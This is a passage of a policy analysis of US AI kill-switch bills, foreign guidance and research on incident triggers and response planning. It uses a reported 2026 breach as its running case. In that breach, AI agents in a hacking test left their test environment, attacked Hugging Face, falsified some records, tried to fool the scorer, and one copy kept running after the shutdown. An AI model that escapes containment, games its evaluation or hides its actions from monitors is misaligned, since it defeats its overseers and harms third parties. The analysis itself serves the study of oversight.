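A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Its petition does not suspend the order, and counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days, and the bill's text does not require it to petition the Secretary first. Federal appeals courts can suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

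The order has no end date and lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. Cato's proposed emergency declarations, by contrast, would lapse within about 14 days unless the legislature approved them. Of the five parts of a response class, the bill specifies who may act and what they may do much better than it specifies when the measure ends.

After notice and the opportunity for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be about 14 times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the larger fine would be about 15% of revenue, and the company might prefer to pay it rather than comply. The Secretary could then ask the attorney general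 to seek a court order, and a company that disobeyed it would risk being held in contempt.

Another clause could weaken the whole scheme. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This may be meant for trivial faults, such as a report in the wrong format. But a software bug that makes a shutdown switch fail is also a technical defect, and on that reading a company could take a month to repair it without penalty. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding failures to carry out an emergency order from this clause.

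### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a response to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover such a case, because the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Both facts raise problems with the bill's text.

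The exclusion for testing is meant to let companies deliberately provoke models to resist shutdown or hide their actions without risking a government order if the models do so. On one reading, it covers everything the agents did in July, because they were running ExploitGym, which is clearly a structured test, and would not have acted without it. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could make a fairly strong case for this reading.

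On the other reading, the test ended when the agents left the environment that OpenAI had built for it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of any test. This reading seems the better one and fits the purpose that the sponsors stated in a press release, but a court might hesitate to impose large fines on that basis. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion that covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so OpenAI could not use the test to excuse agents that falsified their records if a similar clause applied.

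The requirement that a company offer its system to others can also be read in two ways. If it applies to each model separately, the bill did not cover a model that OpenAI had not released. If it applies to the company's large AI systems as a group, OpenAI was covered because it sold access to other models, and so was the unreleased model if it had cost enough to develop.

The revenue test makes the second reading more plausible. A company must have earned $500 million from the technology in the preceding calendar year. A model released in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if the test applied to each model, the law would not cover any model in the year of its release. Developers often replace their models within a year, so it would miss most of the systems it was written for.

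If the bill did apply, the breach would still have to match one of the four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | What happened | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | OpenAI found another version still running on 29 July | Probably not, since OpenAI had overlooked it |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Agents took data and credentials, but most of their actions failed | Almost certainly not |
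| Concealment from a monitor | About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications | Probably, if a monitor relied on those records |
| Loss of control | Agents left the test environment and attacked another company | Very likely |

OpenAI could contest even the last row by arguing that the agents pursued the goal it gave them, a high score, by means it had not intended. This defence is weak because METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. It would be weaker still against the bill's example of a system that subverts a monitoring mechanism.

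The usefulness of the 15-day reporting deadline would have depended on when the 15 days began. If OpenAI became aware of a covered incident when it linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August. That would have been too late to be useful, because OpenAI had shut down the last version it found six days earlier. But OpenAI had known since about 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If the testing exclusion stops at the edge of the test environment, that was arguably already a loss-of-control scenario, and the report would have been extremely valuable because it would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack.

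After a June report, the Secretary might have ordered OpenAI to suspend tests of this kind until it had repaired the containment, which would have prevented the breach. Once the attack had begun, an order would have come too late, as would a restraining order, because the Secretary can direct an order only at "the covered entity at issue" and nobody yet knew which company that was. The audit could still have helped, because inspectors might have found the overlooked version before 29 July.

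The sponsors' claim that the bill also addresses the problem behind the June directive against Anthropic's models is harder to defend. Commerce acted because it thought the models' safeguards were inadequate, and the bill does not count inadequate safeguards as a covered incident. The Secretary could not change that by rule, because the power to update definitions extends to covered companies and systems but not to covered incidents. Congress would have to add a trigger based on capability or credible risk if it wanted the law to replace the export-control directive.

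### When other services depend on the system

A shutdown order would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that companies could lose essential workflows overnight if a model became unavailable, and that a switch triggered too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

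The bill deals with this mainly through its clause on backups and earlier versions. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both provisions belong to the clause on what the rules should require, so the Secretary could consider them and still leave them out. They also place no duty on customers. A hospital whose software does not work properly with an older model would do better to discover this in a drill than on the day of an order.

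A working backup would justify earlier intervention. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless shutdown costs customers $10 million a day without a backup and $2 million a day with one, and that waiting would allow $96 million of harm if the alarm is true. If the Secretary corrects a mistake after seven days, the longest that the reconsideration process should take, the mistake costs $70 million without a backup and $14 million with one. Under the formula C/(C + L), where C is the cost of a needless shutdown and L is the harm from waiting, the Secretary should act if the alarm is at least 42% likely to be true without the backup, but only 13% with it. However, an earlier version of the same model may have the same fault, in which case it would not work as a backup.

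A more basic difficulty, according to Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, is that AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and in data centres, and somebody would have to find every copy before shutting it down. This is manageable for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, though it took OpenAI nine days. Kiteworks, a data security company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company has an interest in alarming potential customers, but it is sensible to ask whether a shutdown method has been tested, because Knight Capital had a trading limit that did not stop any trades.

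The AI Kill Switch Act might not require companies to run tests. It obliges a company to "maintain a technical capability", and regulators could interpret this in a rule as including regular drills. TechTarget reports that companies have already begun adding similar provisions to their contracts with AI vendors. The parties to a contract can set a threshold and a shutdown procedure within weeks, but the contract protects only those who signed it.

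### Three other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch, but the seller, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

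Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. Lieu and Moran's bill largely avoids Paul's objection about breadth because it covers only very expensive systems with very high revenue.

Leaving the decision to the company avoids the risk of officials misusing the power, but a company that bears little of the harm will tend to wait too long. Kennedy's bill would help if a company wanted to stop its system but had never built a way to do so. The bill would not have changed OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue.

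The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for AI agents. The standards would cover finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. For other organisations, the standards would be guidance.

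OpenAI might have found the last running version sooner in July if it had kept a complete inventory of its agents. Verified identities would have helped Hugging Face less, because an intruder using stolen credentials and disposable addresses does not identify its owner. Hugging Face could have refused all unverified agents, but that would have excluded many harmless ones. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet-identity services and could gain customers from it. The standards could still be worthwhile, but NIST would need advice from people who would not profit from them.

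The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, comes closest to giving the government power to act before an incident. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill could therefore apply to an unreleased model that had not yet caused any harm. It would also create a system of licensed, independent organisations to assess developers, and their findings could give the Secretary better evidence than a company's own account.

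That earlier trigger is vaguer, because officials must predict an imminent catastrophe instead of counting ten deaths, and a company will dispute the prediction. As with Cato's trigger, Congress could split this one in two, so that a finding of imminent risk permitted only a brief restriction.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect the deadlines already in state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected it to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law, but a week later she had not released the text.

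| Bill | What would permit or require a stop | Who decides | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident "has occurred" | Secretary of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee, 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Assigned to the House Energy and Commerce Committee; changes outlined 19 November |
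| AI Emergency Button Act | Left to the company | The company | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September; House bill introduced 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for revoking an agent's access | The organisation using the agent | Announced 9 September |

Sources disagree about when the last bill was introduced in the House. Gottheimer's office gives 9 September and ITPro gives 15 September, while WLRN still listed it as not yet introduced on 16 September.

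All four bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, wants his bill passed before then. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the prospects of a new version next year. But President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and overriding a veto would require 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

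The AI Kill Switch Act would apparently let the Secretary order a stop as soon as it became law, since that power does not depend on the rules due within 90 days. The duty to build a shutdown mechanism would come later, so the Secretary could have this power before every company was able to carry out an order.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States and China

Guidance can appear faster than a statute because no legislature has to approve it. NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA issued ten practices for AI in October 2026, while all four bills were waiting in Congress. The practices are voluntary, but a court in a negligence case may compare a company's conduct with them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would make similar standards a condition of selling to the government.

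China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) has written an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI services. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and covers four phases of response: preparation, monitoring and warning, handling the emergency, and learning from it. The guide is only a recommendation, but grading incidents in advance avoids a weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that puts an agent that falsifies one log entry in the same legal category as one that causes ten deaths. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to distinguish between such cases during the emergency, guided only by the word "proportionate".

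China uses a similar four-level scale for cybersecurity incidents in general, and its reporting rules are binding. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to report the more serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. Reports made that quickly will often be incomplete; Hugging Face, for example, could not have named its intruder that soon.

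## Researchers' designs for response plans, and tests of their triggers

An American shutdown order would have little effect on a foreign developer whose agents were attacking hospitals in the United States. Governments would have to cooperate, but they have agreed on very few binding rules for AI. Researchers have proposed ways to prepare for such a crisis, and for emergencies that nobody can predict or that unfold faster than an official can act. They have tested some of these ideas by applying written criteria to past incidents, and they have asked experts what a good threshold would look like.

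### Treaties and powers prepared before a crisis

The United States and China each see AI as a source of national advantage, so neither wants binding limits on its most advanced systems. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect this to change only when a disaster makes the danger of doing nothing obvious. They urge governments to have agreements and emergency powers ready for that moment. They cite as an example the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were willing to adopt one, which saved time once they were willing.

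A ready-made AI treaty would settle its scope, main duties and enforcement before a crisis. Governments could then adopt only the sections that fitted the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce them. Some measures would need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks that involve AI. International bodies could also agree on red lines, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, and on a protocol that starts when somebody crosses one.

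Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend domestic emergency powers that switch on automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, within limits that courts enforce. If AI trading systems failed and froze markets in several countries, regulators could restrict those systems at once under domestic law, while experts from allied countries investigated together and diplomats used existing emergency contacts. Only the treaty would need a new agreement between governments.

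That agreement might never come. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using a draft depends on political will at the time, so a draft saves negotiating time without committing anybody. A government that expects to gain from the crisis can decline to use it. The domestic powers are closer to a pre-commitment, provided the conditions are too precise for officials to argue away.

Past crises have a mixed record of producing lasting cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce such cooperation when the harm is obvious, the major powers suffer about equally, experts already have authority and suitable institutions exist. The pandemic was large enough to prompt cooperation, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. An AI attack on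 one country that seemed to come from another would probably divide governments too, because the harm would be unequal and identifying the attacker would take time. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" to agreeing on rules before a disaster.

### Preparing for scenarios that nobody has predicted

A red line helps only if somebody has foreseen the danger and governments agree on where to draw it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a method that depends less on either condition and that defence and homeland security planners already use. In this method, a capability is something a government can do, such as shutting down a data centre, rather than something an AI model can do.

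Governments more often rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. Scenarios chosen by hand can be just as narrow. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA used for national planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities FEMA drew from the scenarios.

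Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios for their variety. They use four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and pick a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For every scenario they ask whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness (E) and the harm its use would do to others (X), each from 1 to 3.

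A government can turn these ratings into a ranking with whatever rule suits its priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which

it applies, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2.

A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability would be decisive (E = 3). In a pilot, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a system already in use. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment matters in fewer scenarios but can be decisive in them.

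In the pilot, the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, which would be important if a larger panel confirmed it. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Even at 99% each, the response would fail in about one case in nine.

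With this planning, somebody would already have the job, the equipment and the legal power to respond when a crisis began. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Planners who work through this case beforehand learn who would notice, which agency would take charge and what power that agency would need over cloud companies.

Mengesha and colleagues also hope to ease disputes over thresholds. If nearly every rule produces the same ranking, a government can start preparing before it has decided how much risk to accept. That is a good argument for building the capabilities, but without a trigger, even a well-equipped agency would still have to argue during the emergency about when to use them.

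### Laws that wait for AI to have an effect

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes that legislatures pass laws now that stay dormant until AI has a stated effect. If job losses mounted, one set of laws might raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If employment grew, another set might improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Some laws would use a sliding scale, such as restrictions on children's use of AI that tighten as the harm increases. Others would depend on the models themselves, such as a ban on certain training data once models reached a set benchmark.

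This would address the pacing problem, because the legislature would have voted before the effect appeared. It would not help against an agent that breaks into a company over a weekend, since statistics on jobs or schooling take months to collect. Skladany adds that companies could plan better if they knew which rules to expect, and that legislators could always change the laws as technology developed. These two advantages conflict, because companies cannot rely on a rule that legislators readily change.

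An older American law has a workable trigger of this kind. Extended unemployment benefits begin in a state when its insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks is at least 5% and at least 20% above the average for the same weeks of the previous two years. Nobody has to establish why people lost their jobs. Skladany's laws could pay benefits on the same basis. But a law that taxed or restricted AI companies because of job losses would need proof that AI had caused them, and economists could dispute that for years. Skladany gives no numerical thresholds and names no body to decide whether a trigger has been met.

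His sliding scales do have an advantage over a single threshold. Each small change in the metric has only a small consequence, so companies have less reason to manipulate it around one particular value, or to rush a project through before the metric reaches that value, as traders may rush to trade before a halt.

### Legal clauses that run at the agent's speed

Blycha and colleagues want software to apply the law before every action an agent takes. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) starts with a register that links each agent to a responsible person or company. The agent's owner sets out its authority in legal documents written both in ordinary language and in code. A program called the legal interlock then checks each action against the code before the agent can carry it out, and returns one of four verdicts. An invented agent that pays a hospital's suppliers might receive them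 as follows:

| Verdict | Payment the agent wants to make |
|---|---|
| Allow | $800, within its limit of $1,000 |
| Deny | $800 to a supplier on a list of barred companies |
| Escalate | $5,000, so a manager must decide |
| Forward | $800, when all the hospital's agents share a daily limit and only a central system knows the total |

Under this design, people exercise most of their judgment when they write the clauses. A numerical limit is easy to encode. For a clause that depends on a standard of behaviour, such as reasonable care, the interlock uses separate software that interprets meaning. AULA can also include a component that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. Blycha and colleagues let this component narrow an agent's authority or refer a case to a person, but never widen that authority. This guards against dangerous permissions but not wrongful refusals, since a component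 that had learned from an overcautious official would refuse lawful requests at machine speed.

Escalation sends the hard cases back to people, who may not be able to keep up. If an interlock had escalated 2% of the actions in the Hugging Face attack, a manager would have faced about three decisions an hour; at 20%, about 33. Clauses that escalate every doubtful case could therefore bring back the approval fatigue that automation was supposed to relieve.

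A mistake in a clause affects every case the clause covers. Michigan's MiDAS system treated an unreturned questionnaire as fraud, and an interlock would have applied the same rule if an official had written it into a clause. AULA lets drafters add clauses that incorporate the legislation and court decisions relevant to an action. A clause requiring notice and a hearing might have blocked the fraud findings, but only if somebody had included it and the software had interpreted it correctly.

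A court would hear an appeal at its usual speed, after the verdict had taken effect. AULA's records should make the case easier to prove because they show each verdict and the authority behind it. They would also make it easier to find a faulty clause through random checks, without waiting for a court.

Stopping an agent could take longer than Blycha and colleagues' term "legal kill switch" suggests. Withdrawing an agent's authority cancels all credentials derived from that authority, including those of other agents the agent has created. But if a contract between two organisations sets a notice period, AULA delays the withdrawal until that period ends. During 24 hours' notice, agents working at July's average pace could take about 3,900 more actions. Drafters would need an emergency exception with its own trigger.

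It is too early to know how AULA would perform in the field. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and say a simulation of controls on self-copying agents is still to come. Participating organisations could refuse to deal with agents outside the register, but that would not shut those agents down. An interlock also has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment.

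### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

Any trigger that a person applies depends on that person recognising a serious incident from incomplete facts. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well written criteria do this. Their framework decides whether an incident needs an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI laws and from fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

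| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together? |
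| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that matters to other systems or countries? |

An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. So does one that is both severe and spreading across borders, once the assessor reaches those questions. Lesser incidents with wider implications produce an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest as needing no international response. The framework ignores whether anybody intended the harm, because officials seldom know the intent early on. That choice would have suited the Hugging Face breach, where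 investigators took weeks to work out what the agents were trying to do.

The team then worked through ten documented incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers enter an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents, and find 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
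| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm among their users | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report violent conversations with a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
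| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants propaganda where AI developers collect training data | Escalate |

The team also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the result would change. They describe these variants only in outline, so readers cannot tell how sensitive the results were to such changes.

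The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear, such as the spying campaign. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. No single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate, and it was often impossible to tell whether a particular person would have come to harm without AI. Criterion 4 helped by letting assessors treat thousands of related events as one incident.

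The severity scale caused another problem that grouping did not solve. The Grok images and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, because the scale does not describe distress or loss of dignity well. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated on their combined severity, which is hard to reconcile with a scale that has no way to add up harm across categories. The assessors probably relied on their own judgment where the scale fell short. A company that wanted to avoid escalation could have applied the same scale and stopped at level 3.

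The coding agent incident is another awkward case because it produced only an alert, although losing control of a model is supposed to cause immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it may have been impossible to tell whether anyone had lost control. If so, slow attribution can prevent escalation even under a trigger that was meant to avoid waiting for evidence.

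### Why serious incidents go unnoticed

Gomez and colleagues found similar weaknesses in existing laws, several of which apply only after harm is confirmed. As they read California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect the theft but not know what the thieves do afterwards. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to report even one case.

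The EU's rules for digital failures at financial companies require those companies to combine incidents that share a root cause. Other laws consider each incident separately. SB 53, for example, has no provision for combining incidents, so a thousand small failures with the same cause may never count as a large one.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. The EU AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer on duty cannot identify such a breach from a monitoring screen. SB 53's numerical definition of catastrophe is easier to check but excludes much serious harm. The EU's financial rules are more practical, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest that lawmakers choose measurable substitutes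 for vague legal tests before an incident occurs.

The hardest cases have no clear beginning or end. According to Gomez and colleagues, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis. Depending on whether that number triggers an escalation, the plan would escalate either constantly or never. The researchers propose setting a normal level and escalating when the rate rises too far above it, as banks do with fraud losses.

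Choosing the normal level would be difficult. Hilbert's figure for a similar group is about a quarter higher, apparently because he assumed more users. A trigger based on the share of users would avoid that discrepancy. More seriously, an alarm for unusual changes counts whatever harm was there at the start as normal. If MiDAS was as inaccurate in its first month as it was overall, its error rate would never have looked abnormal. The alarm therefore also needs a fixed upper limit on the rate.

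Better triggers are of little use to people who lack the information to apply them. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after they completed their analysis, fits this description well. OpenAI's staff knew by about 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. This arguably met the criterion for losing control, but no government or potential victim could have known. But according to Gomez and Machado, intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

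The study shows gaps in specific rules, which lawmakers can check by reading those rules. It provides much weaker evidence that the eight criteria work. The same researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents, applied the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They also tested only ten incidents. Even if the criteria had classified ten randomly chosen incidents perfectly, their true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Because the researchers chose notable incidents, the study provides almost no evidence about how many false alarms the criteria would raise among thousands of minor ones.

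### What experts want from thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what makes a good threshold. The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were researchers from universities, companies and other institutions. Those who gave their backgrounds were spread fairly evenly across academia, government, business and civil society, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain.

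Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores for some of the statements most relevant to fixing responses in advance. In the survey, a "red line" is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a "risk threshold" is a level of probable harm.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
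| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Some thresholds should use the computing power spent on training | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
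| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts largely agreed that companies should not control the process and that outsiders should check the results. They favoured setting thresholds through panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and people whom AI might harm, rather than leaving the decision to companies or governments alone. They disagreed most about computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and nearly as much about whether a capability threshold should determine when to pause development. Participants from business were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, with an average of 0.5 against 1.33, although the business group was small.

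The neutral score for strict decisions is the most relevant to pre-commitment. Participants wanted thresholds that governments could enforce, but on average they neither supported nor opposed a fixed consequence for crossing a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for a given capability. An enforceable threshold without a settled consequence is only part of a response class, so officials would have to decide the rest during the emergency.

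Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have encouraged support for thresholds, because it never asked whether they were a good idea. Some participants raised that doubt themselves. The answers are also two years old, and an expert who was neutral about strict rules in 2024 might support or oppose them after the incidents of 2026.

### Decisions under pressure

The assessors in the escalation study considered what evidence would have been available at each point, but they already knew how each incident had turned out. OpenAI's staff on 27 June had an alarm, an explanation that seemed innocent and a test that was still running. Escalating a case on paper is also easier, because no manager objects, no customer loses a service and nobody has to answer for a false alarm. A rule that fails under these conditions will probably fail in a crisis too, but one that succeeds may still fail when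 people are tired or have something to lose.

A survey has the same limitation, because it indicates which rules experts would support but not whether the people in charge would follow them. An expert can favour a pause without giving up any revenue, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made the promise costly to keep.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency, come somewhat closer to a real decision. Gomez and colleagues based their method on these exercises and want to repeat the work with a wider range of participants. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend them, and report that Chatham House's exercises have made participants think about the wider consequences of their choices. That helps with planning but does not measure speed. Organisers could measure it by recording when the alarm arrived, when somebody identified the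 system, when a person with authority made a decision and when the last copy of the system stopped running.

Blycha and colleagues recommend something similar for government departments, which would rehearse withdrawing authority from each class of agent while AULA recorded how long the agent took to stop. Those records would not include the hours that people spent deciding to give the order. To include them, the organisers would have to start timing at the alarm and hold some drills without warning, preferably at a weekend. Even then, staff who suspected a drill might shut down a system more readily than if they thought real customers depended on it.
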